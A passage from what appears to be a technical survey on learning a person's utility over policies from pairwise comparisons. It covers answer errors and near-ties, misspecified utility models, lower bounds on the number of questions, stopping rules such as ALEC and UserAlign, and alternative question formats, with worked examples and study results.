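The system could ask the same question $n$ times and accept the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average is to fall far from its expected value, the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2n(0.731-0.5)^2}$. This bound falls below 5% at $n = 29$, but an exact calculation shows that 11 repeats are enough. If the system instead stops as soon as one policy is three answers ahead, it makes about as many errors and needs six questions on average, which is still more than half of the ten-question interview.

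Closer pairs need far more repeats. If B were worth 9.8, the same bound would require about 2,400 repeats to avoid a loss of 0.2 units. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, proved that near-ties can make learning impractically slow under the logistic and probit models if the system can't choose its own questions. Their method for systems that can choose also repeats each question, but it treats a nearly even split as evidence that the two options are worth about the same to the person. This restricts the possible weights, so the system moves on to another question.

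A system that holds beliefs about utility can also combine answers to different questions. With a slope of 0.5, one comparison of A with B raises the expected utility of the recommendation from 7.2 to 8.17. Three independent answers to that question raise it to 8.39, and asking about A and B twice and A and C once raises it to 8.40. Repeating a question has no special advantage here, because every answer is evidence about the same utility function. It is also riskier, because a person who remembers their first answer may give it again.

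### Near-ties and margins of error

Under the logistic model, the system gives less weight to answers about nearly equal policies. Suppose the system has established that two policies differ by 0.2 units, but not which is better. With a slope of 0.5, an answer multiplies the odds that the chosen policy is better by only 1.1. If the policies differ by 6 units, the factor is 20. A system that assumes a constant error rate of 5% would use a factor of 19 in both cases, so it would give far too much weight to an answer about nearly equal policies.

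A system without probabilities can instead allow a margin of error. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) describes minimax-regret methods as unsuitable for inaccurate and inconsistent answers. That objection is fair for versions that assume error-free answers, but Vayanos and colleagues designed their limit on total error to address it.

A margin works poorly for logistic errors, though, because they can occur at any gap. With a slope of 0.5, the error rate drops to 5% only when the gap reaches 5.9 units. If the system allows a margin that wide when comparing A with B, the answer "A" still rules out $u_2$, but the answer "B" rules out nothing. Discounting makes better use of few answers if the slope is roughly right.

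### An error rate set too low

The next table shows how a single answer, choosing B over A, changes the system's beliefs under different assumed error rates. For simplicity, the error rate within each row is the same for every pair. The system recommends B in every row.

| Assumed error rate | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Expected regret reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 30% | 64% | 6% | 0.95 |
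| 5% | 6% | 93% | 1% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 98.5% | 0.2% | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

If people answer wrongly 27% of the time, the first row is correct, and a system that assumes a 5% error rate calculates an expected regret about a fifth of the true value. One later answer of "A" would cancel the mistake in any of the first three rows, but a system that stops when its expected regret looks small may stop before asking another question. Further answers can also increase the overconfidence. After six answers of "B" and four of "A", the odds should shift towards $u_2$ by a factor of about 7, but a system that assumes 5% shifts them by a factor of 361.

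Studies of how machines infer goals from human feedback also suggest that overestimating a person's reliability is more dangerous than underestimating it. In experiments with a biased simulated person, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that using the correct reliability mattered more when the default was too high than when it was too low. The kind of mistake matters too. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports very poor inference when a system assumed random mistakes but the person was short-sighted. Assuming the right kind of mistake often helped greatly, even with the wrong settings. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives more reason to think that imperfect models of people can be good enough. These studies mostly concern learning from behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about interviews.

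A system can check its assumed error rate by asking a few questions twice. Someone who errs 27% of the time contradicts themselves on 39% of repeated questions, compared with 10% for someone who errs 5% of the time. But a few repeats can't measure the rate precisely, so it is safer to start by assuming a high rate, even though the system then learns more slowly.

### When outcomes are only estimates

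Correct answers don't protect the person from errors in the value vectors. Suppose P's outcomes are (6, 6) and Q's are (9, 2), but a simulation estimates Q's as (9, 4). The person's weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the system has learned (0.6, 0.4).

| | True weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| True outcomes | P 6.0, Q 5.5 | P 6.0, Q 6.2 |
| Estimated outcomes | P 6.0, Q 6.5 | P 6.0, Q 7.0 |

The system recommends Q, and the person loses 0.5 units. Correcting only the weights would still lead to Q, and so would correcting only the outcomes. It therefore isn't always possible to divide regret neatly between the two causes. The usual method is to ask what the system would have recommended with the true utility function and the same estimates. Call that policy $\tilde\pi$ and the best policy $\pi^*$. Then

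$$r_T = \underbrace{U(\pi^*) - U(\tilde\pi)}_{\text{wrong outcomes}} + \underbrace{U(\tilde\pi) - U(\hat\pi_T)}_{\text{wrong utility}}.$$

In the example, this attributes the whole loss to the outcomes. The second term can be negative if a mistake about utility offsets a mistake about outcomes.

Suppose all outcomes lie between 0 and 1, every estimate is within $\epsilon_v$ of the truth, and the errors in the weights add up to at most $\epsilon_w$. The system then misjudges each policy's utility by at most $\epsilon_v + \epsilon_w$, so simple regret is at most $2(\epsilon_v + \epsilon_w)$. More questions reduce only $\epsilon_w$, so they cannot bring this bound below $2\epsilon_v$. An answer about inaccurate value vectors is still good evidence about the weights, because the person judged the numbers on the screen. A system that only counts wins can be misled by such an answer, because it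 credits the win to a policy that may not produce those numbers.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated utility also favours policies whose utility was overestimated by chance. If 25 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2 units too high on average. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, deal with this by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each estimate and choosing the policy with the highest result. They set the multiple so that, with a chosen probability, every policy is at least as good as its reduced estimate.

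For example, suppose one policy has an estimated utility of 6.5 with a standard error of 1, and another has 6.2 with a standard error of 0.2. For 95% confidence and independent errors, the rule subtracts a multiple of 1.95 standard errors from each estimate. This leaves about 4.5 and 5.8, so the rule chooses the second policy, whose utility is at least 5.8 at that confidence level. With a large enough multiple, the bound on regret depends on how precisely the best policy is estimated, so one badly measured alternative doesn't loosen it.

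Choosing the policy with the better guarantee means giving up some expected utility, because somebody with no other information who wanted the highest expected utility would still choose the first policy. Chernozhukov and colleagues take the measure of welfare as given. If the weights are also uncertain, a guarantee about the person's utility has to cover that uncertainty.

### Learning outcomes and utility together

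More simulations of a policy the person would never choose are wasted, so it helps to learn about utility early. In *Interactively Learning the User's Utility for Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits*, Reymond, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) gave their system one budget for sampling policies and another for asking questions. Each sample of a policy returns a noisy vector of outcomes. For two objectives, the system represents uncertainty about the person's linear utility with 100 possible weight vectors, and it assumes a 5% chance that an answer is mistaken.

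The method chooses which policy to sample by drawing a possible utility function and set of outcomes from its current probability distribution, then picking the policy that looks best or second best under that draw. Its questions ask the person to compare plausible outcomes of the two leading policies. Reymond and colleagues tested several ways of timing the questions on 10,000 randomly generated problems.

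| Timing of questions | Best policy found |
|---|---|
| After sampling all policies equally | 67.0% |
| After all targeted sampling | 67.8% |
| Before all sampling | 72.7% |
| Spread evenly through the sampling | 75.1% |
| None needed, utility known | 83.3% |

Asking all the questions last hardly improves on sampling every policy equally, because the system has no information about which trade-offs matter while it samples, so it spreads its samples too thinly. Asking them first works better, although the outcomes shown in the first questions are more or less random. Spreading the questions out was better than either on 86% of the problems.

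The last row separates the two sources of error. Even with the true utility function, the system missed the best policy 16.7% of the time because of wrong outcomes. Having to learn the utility function added another 8.2 percentage points with evenly spread questions and 15.5 with late ones. These figures count wrong recommendations, not lost utility, so they don't show which source caused more regret.

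Reymond and colleagues then built a planner that decides at each step whether to sample or ask a question, by simulating how the remaining budgets might be used. On 30 new problems, with 100,000 simulations, it found the best policy 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.5% when questions were spread evenly and 85.3% when the utility was known. The planner closed about a third of the gap between those two figures, but it needs a lot of computation and would struggle with many policies or objectives. An agency could get some of the benefit much more simply by simulating its policies roughly, asking a few questions, and using the rest of its computing time on the leading candidates.

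### A utility function of the wrong form

More questions and better simulations don't help if the system assumes linear utility and the person's utility isn't linear. Suppose the candidates are P with outcomes (10, 0), Q with (0, 10) and R with (4, 4). The person's utility is the lower of the two outcomes, so R is worth 4 and P and Q are worth 0. The system asks the person to choose between P and Q, and the person, who is indifferent, picks P. The system infers that the first objective has at least half the weight. P then scores at least 5 and R scores 4, so the system recommends P and calculates its maximum regret as zero. The true regret is 4, the largest possible.

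A system that keeps only the convex coverage set would have discarded R before the first question. If R stays on the list, asking about it can reveal the problem. The person prefers R to P, which implies a weight below 0.4 on the first objective, and R to Q, which implies the same for the second, so the weights can't sum to one. A system that assumes error-free answers then finds no utility function consistent with them, which shows that something is wrong. A system that allows for mistakes may attribute the contradiction to answering errors and continue with the same model.

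*How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real choices fit the usual formulas. Israeli participants gave their ideal division of a public budget and then chose between pairs of other divisions. If someone's ideal is (50, 30, 20) and the alternatives are (41, 30, 29), (43, 40, 17) and (43, 26, 31), a model that adds up the absolute differences from the ideal favours the first. A model based on straight-line distance favours the second, and one based on the smallest ratio of actual to ideal funding favours the third.

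Ten polls each compared two of five such models. Only 42% of participants gave ten answers that all agreed with one of the two, though this is far more than the roughly 0.2% expected from random answers. Allowing one inconsistent answer in ten added only about 10 percentage points. The questions deliberately covered cases where the models disagree, so all five might fit people's answers to ordinary questions better.

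Near-ties didn't explain the misfit either. When Amster and colleagues excused choices in which the rejected option was up to 15% better, over half the participants still didn't fit. This is a problem for the logistic model, in which mistakes concentrate near ties. However, inattention was common. More than a third of the responses failed a check that included the participant's own stated ideal budget as an option, and the reported results exclude these responses.

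Weaker assumptions did much better. In one poll, when one budget was closer to a participant's ideal on some issues and no further from it on any, 91% of participants chose that budget at least nine times in ten. A system could assume only this kind of property and infer the rest from the answers, but it would learn more slowly than one that assumes a formula. A simple formula can still work for some decisions, since linear predictions were fairly accurate in the heart-transplant study.

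### Several priorities in one person

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) questions whether a person has a single ranking of policies. In its model, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most lives or protecting their family, each with its own ranking of the policies. The priorities have weights but may conflict in ways that the person can't resolve.

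Some priorities also don't show up in the answers when questions concern single cases. Suppose a rule must hand out two equal goods, and each can go to a relative or to a stranger. A person puts a weight of 0.9 on equal shares and 0.1 on helping the relative. When asked who should get the first good, they don't know who will get the second. Giving the first good to the relative makes the shares equal if the stranger gets the second, and giving it to the stranger makes them equal if the relative gets the second. These two effects cancel out, so only the small preference for the relative affects the answers.

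A standard system recommends giving everything to the relative. That rule is worth 0.1 to the person, whereas giving each recipient one good is worth 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such questions can reveal the weight on equality in cases like this. Questions about whole policies avoid the problem, as long as the value vector includes a measure of equality.

Whole-policy questions can still leave a person torn. For two policies, let $\Delta_j$ be the first policy's advantage on priority $j$ and $\omega_j$ the weight of that priority. The evidence for each policy is

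$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\Delta_j, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\Delta_j, 0).$$

A person is indifferent if the total $s^+ + s^-$ is small, and conflicted if it is large but the two sides nearly balance. Suppose survival and fairness each have a weight of 0.5. If a policy is 0.8 better on survival and 0.7 worse on fairness than the alternative, it has 0.4 in its favour and 0.35 against it, and the choice is painful. If it is 0.05 better on survival and otherwise identical, it has 0.025 in its favour and nothing against it, and the choice is trivial. The logistic model uses only the differences, 0.05 and 0.025, so it treats both choices as near-ties.

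Flanigan and Si simulated a system that requires an answer even when the person is conflicted or indifferent. A rule had to choose one of five candidates described by five features, and the simulations used 40 random sets of weights. The system assumed that answers followed a logistic model and chose its questions by information gain. The simulated person followed that model when they had a clear preference but departed from it when conflicted or indifferent.

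| Answer when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The regrets are shares of the utility at stake. The first column gives the average over decisions, and the second gives the regret for the worst single decision. Questioning continued until the estimates settled, so a longer interview wouldn't have removed these errors. The errors in the weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, but they rarely changed the choice. The low averages are reassuring for a rule that handles many cases, but less so for a single, unusual choice of policy.

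Letting the person say that they can't decide helped considerably. With a moderate amount of indecision, average regret after 25 questions was 0.03%, compared with 1.2% when the person had to choose and answered exactly as the logistic model predicts, and 1.8% when the system discarded undecided answers. Like the near-ties that Shao and colleagues search for, an undecided answer narrows down the weights because it shows that the evidence on the two sides is small or nearly balanced. Whether the person could distinguish conflict from indifference made almost no difference.

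The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision to avoid thinking, which is why Amster and colleagues left that option out of their polls. Some evidence suggests that the indecision itself is real. In 20 interviews about kidney allocation, 18 participants showed signs of it, such as hedging, going back and forth or saying the choice was hard.

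### What true utility can mean

Many psychologists hold that people partly construct their preferences while answering. A person who has never compared deaths on a waiting list with unequal access to transplants may not have decided how to trade one against the other until a question requires it. The form of the question can then affect the result. In a well-known type of experiment, people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the large one. The two Amsterdam traffic experts agreed after ranking questions but not after pairwise ones. Mistakes could explain this, and so could preferences that formed during the interview.

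Most elicitation methods don't allow for this possibility. Reymond and colleagues, for example, use a single 5% error rate for both mistakes and changes of preference. But if an early question leads somebody to care more about fairness, their later answers will consistently reflect the change, and averaging won't remove it.

One reply is that a utility model doesn't have to describe anything in the person's head, because it can be tested on answers that the system didn't use for fitting. If the model predicts these held-out answers well, the person's preferences have enough structure to guide a recommendation. But the model's accuracy has to be judged against how reliably the person answers. If someone answers correctly 73% of the time, even a perfect model can't be expected to predict more than 73% of their answers. Ten held-out questions are also too few to measure accuracy precisely for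 one person, since eight correct predictions are compatible with a long-run accuracy from about 49% to 94%.

Held-out choices from the same interview can't fully address the objection, because the earlier questions may have shaped those choices too. A stronger test would randomize the order and format of the questions, or repeat the interview some weeks later. If the same policy comes out best each time, it matters much less whether the person had the preference before the interview or formed it during it.

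"True utility" can then mean the valuation that best fits the choices a person makes and stands by when they understand the outcomes and nobody steers them with the questions. Under this definition, a statement about simple regret is a claim about what the person would choose on reflection, and evidence can contradict it. Flanigan and Si more cautiously measure regret with a weighted sum of priorities, without claiming that the person most prefers the policy with the highest sum.

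If the person remains torn between two policies after reflection, neither reading gives a reliable figure for the regret of choosing one over the other. A system can still rule out policies that the person would clearly reject in favour of another. It must recommend one of the rest, but it should tell the person that the choice between them is unresolved.

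## How large the budget must be, and when to stop early

A system that asks $T$ yes-or-no questions can receive at most $2^T$ different sets of answers. Its recommendation rule returns one policy for each set, so it can recommend at most $2^T$ policies. A system needs at least seven questions to be able to recommend each of the 75 traffic-light settings in Amsterdam, because six questions allow only 64 recommendations.

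If K policies are equally likely to be the best, the chance of recommending the best one after T answers is at most $2^T/K$. For 75 policies and five questions, this limit is 43%. If 10% of answers are wrong, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits instead of 1, so finding the best of 1,024 policies with near certainty takes at least 19 questions.

These are minimums, and a system can approach them only by making assumptions about the person's utility. From wins and losses alone, it can't be sure which policy is best until every other policy has lost at least once. Each question produces one loser, so K policies need K − 1 comparisons. For the 25 housing policies, counting gives a minimum of five questions. Seven were enough with value vectors, and wins and losses alone would require 24.

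### Binary search along a front

With two objectives, a system can sometimes reach the minimum exactly. Suppose four policies have the value vectors (0, 10), (5, 9), (8, 6) and (10, 0). Each step along this list improves the first objective and worsens the second. The loss per unit gained is 0.2, then 1, then 3. It grows because the front is convex, meaning it bulges outwards.

A person with linear utility gives weight $w$ to the first objective and $1-w$ to the second. They prefer the next policy in the list whenever the loss per unit gained is below $w/(1-w)$. Their utility therefore rises along the list up to the best policy and falls afterwards, so comparing two neighbours shows which side the best policy is on.

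If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the four policies are worth 3.0, 6.2, 7.4 and 7.0. The system first asks the person to compare the second policy with the third. The person prefers the third, which eliminates both the first and the second. The system then asks the person to compare the third with the fourth, and recommends the third. Each question halves the list, so 1,024 policies need 10 questions instead of 1,023.

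The search requires only that utility rises and then falls along the list, which can happen even when utility isn't linear. In the earlier example where the person's utility was the lower of two outcomes, comparing neighbours would have led to the right policy.

Mistakes are a bigger problem, because neighbours on a long list are nearly equal. The first of the ten questions compares the 512th policy with the 513th, and a wrong answer eliminates the half that contains the best policy. The system can instead compare the policies one third and two thirds of the way along the list, then drop the third of the list on the loser's side. These policies are easier to tell apart, but the search takes about 17 questions.

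### More objectives and weaker assumptions

Three or more objectives don't put the policies in a single order, but we can still count. Suppose the system has to learn the person's weights, scaled to length one, to within an error of $\varepsilon$. Each set of answers leads to one estimate, which is close enough only for weights within $\varepsilon$ of it. The system therefore needs enough different estimates to cover all possible weights. With $d$ objectives, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of estimates by about $2^{d-1}$, which gives

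$$T \ge (d-1)\,\log_2 \frac{c}{\varepsilon},$$

where $c$ depends on the number of objectives and on which weights are possible. The minimum is therefore of order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For six non-negative weights and an error of 0.05, it is 19 questions, and each halving of the error adds about five more. Participants in the heart transplant study answered about 40 questions to reach that precision, so even a perfect rule for choosing yes-or-no questions would have saved only about half of them. (Full use of the third answer, "too close to call", could have saved more.)

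This bound assumes linear utility and error-free answers, and it applies only if the system has to learn the weights. If the person is choosing from a fixed list of $K$ policies, a counting argument gives a minimum of $\log_2 K$ questions, regardless of the number of objectives.

If we assume only that utility rises with every objective, the number of questions can grow exponentially. Suppose each of $d$ objectives is either met or not met, and the candidates are all the policies that meet exactly half of them. No candidate dominates another, so the person could rank them in any order, and an answer about two of them provides no information about the rest. The system is back to $K-1$ comparisons, where

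$$K = \binom{d}{d/2} \approx \frac{2^d}{\sqrt{\pi d/2}}.$$

That means 19 questions for six objectives, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty. Accepting a larger loss doesn't reduce these numbers, because the person might value one policy highly and all the others hardly at all. For a shorter list, the limit is still one less than the number of policies, so 25 policies never need more than 24 error-free comparisons.

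### Stopping when the recommendation is good enough

These minimums apply to the worst case or to an average, and some people's preferences are much easier to determine than others'. A system with a fixed budget, such as sequential halving, uses the whole budget however clear the early results are. A stopping rule ends the interview once the maximum or expected regret falls below a tolerance, or once the next question is worth less than the effort of answering it. But these conditions may not be met before the person loses patience, so a practical system also needs a cap on the number of questions.

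Checking after every answer can make a system overconfident. Running an ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate at ten points during an interview gives about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Bayesian probabilities don't need a correction, because they depend only on the questions and answers, not on why the system asked the questions or when it planned to stop. However, they are only as reliable as the prior and the response model.

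Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, use this property in a procedure called ALEC. It is based on the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method from the 1970s in which people state how many times better one option is than another, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Each of these ratio judgments has 17 possible values, counting both directions, so it can carry up to 4.1 bits, compared with 1 bit for a bare preference. If someone rates water twice as high as coffee and twice as high as soda, the two judgments also imply that coffee and soda are equal, which two bare preferences for water would not.

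ALEC has four steps:

1. Ask enough questions to link all $n$ options, directly or through chains of comparisons. The experiments use $n$ questions for this.
2. Give each option a positive score, called its priority, so that the ratios between priorities fit the judgments as closely as possible. Rank the options by priority.
3. Compare the leader with the highest-ranked rival it hasn't yet met. If it has met every rival, do the same for the option in second place, and so on.
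4. Update the priorities and the ranking, then stop or return to step 3.

The ranking changes during the interview, so a new leader can emerge that hasn't been compared directly with some of its rivals. Comparing a pair directly reduces the uncertainty about the gap between them more than any other single question, and it halves the standard error if only a chain of three judgments linked them before. This doesn't prove that the gaps between the leader and its rivals are always the best ones to examine, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek call the procedure a simple heuristic.

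### ALEC's stopping bound

ALEC stops when the leader is unlikely to be much worse than the best option. Let $\hat x_j$ be the logarithm of option $j$'s estimated priority and $\ell$ the leader. For a tolerated relative loss of $\varepsilon$, the probability that the leader falls short by more than this is at most

$$\beta_\varepsilon = \sum_{j \ne \ell} F_\nu\!\left(-\frac{\hat x_\ell - \hat x_j - \ln(1-\varepsilon)}{s\sqrt{R_{\ell j}}}\right).$$

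Here $s$ is the estimated size of the error in one judgment, and $F_\nu$ is the cumulative Student's t distribution, which accounts for estimating $s$ from few answers. $R_{\ell j}$ measures how indirectly the judgments link the two options. If a single chain of judgments links them, $R_{\ell j}$ is the number of judgments in that chain. Additional chains reduce it, just as parallel wires reduce electrical resistance. Each term is the probability that a particular rival beats the leader by more than the tolerance, and the sum of the terms is an upper bound on the probability that any rival does.

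Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate the procedure with published judgments about seven drinks. After six judgments, water leads with a priority of 0.353, ahead of coffee at 0.176 and milk at 0.088. With no tolerance for loss, the bound is 35%. Coffee and milk each contribute about 7 percentage points. Milk has half of coffee's priority but contributes as much because a chain of four judgments separates it from water. ALEC compares water with tea and then with beer, and the bound falls to 5%. A system with a threshold of 10% would stop after these 8 of the 21 possible judgments.

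For practical use, they recommend a tolerance of 5%, a threshold of 10% and a cap of $2n$ more questions after the first $n$. The table shows how this worked in simulations, with 1,000 runs per row.

| Options | Typical error in a judgment | Additional questions (cap) | Runs stopped by the bound | Losses above 5% in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16% | 14.0 (22) | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 35% | 16.4 (22) | 51% | 1.8% |
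| 11 | 65% | 18.2 (22) | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 16% | 20.2 (30) | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 35% | 23.7 (30) | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 65% | 26.6 (30) | 28% | 9.5% |

The rule saved 11% to 36% of the additional questions, or 8% to 24% of all questions. In runs that the bound stopped, excessive losses occurred at most 9.5% of the time. This is within the permitted 10%, but the confidence interval extends to 13.5%. The other runs reached the cap without meeting the threshold, which happened in 72% of runs with 15 options and the noisiest answers.

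The result also depends on how much noise the system initially assumes. When Calvo Pascual and Mazurek halved the assumed noise, the system stopped sooner, but the rate of excessive losses with the noisiest answers rose to 17–18%. This is the usual risk of assuming too low an error rate.

Most of the benefit of stopping early came from asking fewer questions, which a well-chosen fixed budget can also achieve. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek compared the stopping rule with fixed budgets that allowed at least as many questions as the rule asked on average. With the recommended settings, the rule found the best option significantly more often in only one of six scenarios, and the fixed budget never did significantly better. With 15 options, making 45 of the 105 possible comparisons identified the best option 65% to 86% of the time, depending on the noise, and making all 105 did so 68% to 86% of the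 time.

ALEC isn't suited to long lists. It doesn't use value vectors, so it would need about 75 judgments on the Amsterdam settings before it could choose its first adaptive question. Even with 15 options, the whole interview averages 35 to 42 questions. The simulations assumed independent errors of constant size and involved no real people. People may not be able to give meaningful ratios. Zintgraf and colleagues considered letting people state how strongly they prefer an option, but judged the risk of misinterpreting such answers too high.

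### A few questions about a pool of responses

Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, apply a stopping rule to answers that give only a preference. Their system, UserAlign, generates a pool of 20 text responses or 40 images and picks one for a particular user. A pretrained model turns each response into a value vector of 64 or 512 numbers, and UserAlign models the user's utility as linear in these numbers.

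UserAlign chooses its questions using essentially the "current solution" rule from the work on minimax regret. Each question pairs the best response under the current estimate of the weights with the rival that would cause the most regret under any weights not yet ruled out. Once this regret is below a tolerance, the system stops and recommends the response that is best under the current estimate.

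Pădurean and colleagues first define the set of possible weights in a way that allows for logistic mistakes. They prove that, with high probability, the recommended response is within the tolerance of the best. But this set shrinks too slowly for an interview. With 64 numbers per response and their settings, the formula can't exclude any weights until the user has given about 450 answers. UserAlign therefore also discards all weights that disagree with any answer, as if users never made mistakes. Pădurean and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic for short sessions about a single task.

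The shortcut can make the system stop when contradictory answers should lead it to ask more questions. If two answers contradict each other, there may be no weights left that fit all the answers. The system then keeps only its best estimate, under which its recommendation has zero regret, so it stops immediately.

In simulations, UserAlign reached good responses with fewer questions than either the version that allows for mistakes or a baseline that asked about random pairs and then fitted the weights. Pădurean and colleagues also recruited 960 online workers, each of whom compared the system's final choice with the model's default response. The table shows how often participants who followed their own tastes preferred the final choice.

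| Task | Questions | Random response | Random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice (20 responses) | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food advice (20 responses) | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images (40 responses) | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images (40 responses) | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Five questions, the fewest that can single out one response from 20, were enough to beat the default answer about four times in five. UserAlign's lead over random pairs is less certain, because each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points, and the lead for images is well within that range. The lead was larger when participants played a described character. For images after 20 questions, for example, UserAlign scored 90.0% and random pairs 81.5%.

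The study used fixed budgets, so it didn't test the stopping rule on real people. Its results suggest that stopping early might make more sense for images than for food, since five more questions about food raised the success rate by 6.6 points, while ten more about images raised it by only 2.6. Success meant beating the default answer, which is easier than finding the best response in the pool, so these figures can't be converted into simple regret.

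### Rankings, curves and ratings

So far every question has asked for a comparison of two options, but other formats can collect more information at once. Four policies can be ranked in 24 ways, so one ranking can replace at least five pairwise questions. Whether this saves effort depends on how long the ranking takes to produce.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested this in 2018 with two formats. People either inserted each new option into a full ranking, or picked the best option and sorted the rest into groups. With simulated users, both led to better options than pairwise questions after the same number of queries, especially when answers were noisy. Part of this advantage probably came from the simulation. It drew new errors for every option at each step, so the system got a fresh judgment of the whole list each time, whereas a real person is more likely to leave the existing order alone.

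The advantage disappeared with the 50 online workers, who preferred ranking but did about equally well with every format. In one minute, they answered about 15 pairwise questions, but 8 to 10 in the other formats. They liked grouping least and felt that the system understood them best with pairwise questions. The two Amsterdam traffic experts needed about half as many ranking queries as pairwise ones, but both spent longer on whichever format came first. Counting queries therefore overstates ranking's advantage, though people's preference for it is a good reason to offer it.

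For two objectives, a person can also choose from a whole curve. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) applies this to differential privacy, which protects individuals' data by adding noise while a model is trained. More noise gives stronger privacy but lower accuracy. The system draws a hypothetical curve of the accuracy available at each level of privacy, and the decision-maker picks their favourite point.

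One pick can reveal a great deal under the utility function that Yang and colleagues assume:

$$u(p, a) = \min\!\left(\frac{p}{w_1}, \frac{a}{w_2}\right), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1,$$

where $p$ is privacy and $a$ is accuracy, both scaled from 0 to 1. At the person's favourite point the two fractions are equal. If they pick a privacy of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.9 without error, the weights must be 0.4 and 0.6, and the system has learned the whole function from one question. A pairwise answer would only have narrowed the range of possible weights.

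In a test that isolated the type of question, carefully chosen curves led to the most accurate weights. Random curves did about as well as carefully chosen pairs, and random pairs did worst. But the decision-makers were simulated and, apart from random errors, followed the assumed utility function. The test also counted choosing from a curve and choosing between two points as one interaction each, without measuring how long either would take a person.

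If the true curve is already available and the person can pick their favourite point on it, no further questions are needed. Hypothetical curves are useful when the true one takes a lot of computation, as in this application, where each point requires repeated training to find good settings. But like other hypothetical options, hypothetical curves may raise false hopes, and the format doesn't extend easily to the 11 objectives in Amsterdam.

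At the other extreme, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is quick to give but carries little information. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) let a system divide one budget between ratings and pairwise comparisons to choose the best option, or the best few, from a set of 10 to 160. They assumed that ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, and that a comparison used two or three times as much of the budget as a rating.

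Their system favours the question that most reduces uncertainty about options near the cutoff, per unit of cost. For most of the process, it doesn't use the expected value of information, because a single yes-or-no answer often can't change the selection, the deadlock Boutilier described. Near the end it switches to the one-step rule, since there are no later questions to prepare for. In practice, it mostly collects ratings across the whole list first and then compares the leading options.

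When a comparison used twice as much of the budget as a rating, comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture. This is plausible, because an answer with a constant 85% accuracy carries 0.39 bits and one with 75% accuracy carries 0.19. When a comparison used as much of the budget as three ratings instead of two, the expected loss rose by 57% to 167% for comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% for the mixture. Ratings alone did worse everywhere, with losses 1.3 to 16 times as large as the mixture's. Using ratings for the first half of the budget and comparisons for the second sometimes did nearly as well as the full method.

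These results come from simulated evaluators and assumptions about how much effort each type of question takes. The budgets were equivalent to four ratings per option, or 160 for a list of 40, which suits a panel sorting job applicants better than one official answering ten questions. Much of the benefit of ratings here comes from ruling out weak options, and an official can already rule out most weak policies using the policies' value vectors. Before adding ratings to an interview, a system's designers should time a few people on both formats, because whether ratings are worthwhile depends on the ratio of those times.

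Weighing the value of a question against how much of the budget it uses can also help decide between asking a person and running another test. In *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026), a system can either test a design directly or ask an expert which of two designs would perform better. The utility function is known in advance, so the expert's answers are evidence about outcomes rather than about anyone's preferences. In the experiments, comparisons that used little of the budget substantially improved the results for a given budget, and the system relied on direct tests when comparisons used a lot of the budget or were unreliable. A housing agency could ask its officials both which policy they expect to perform better and which results they would prefer, but it would have to keep the two kinds of question apart, because an official who expects a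 policy to fail may reject it even if they would like its predicted results.
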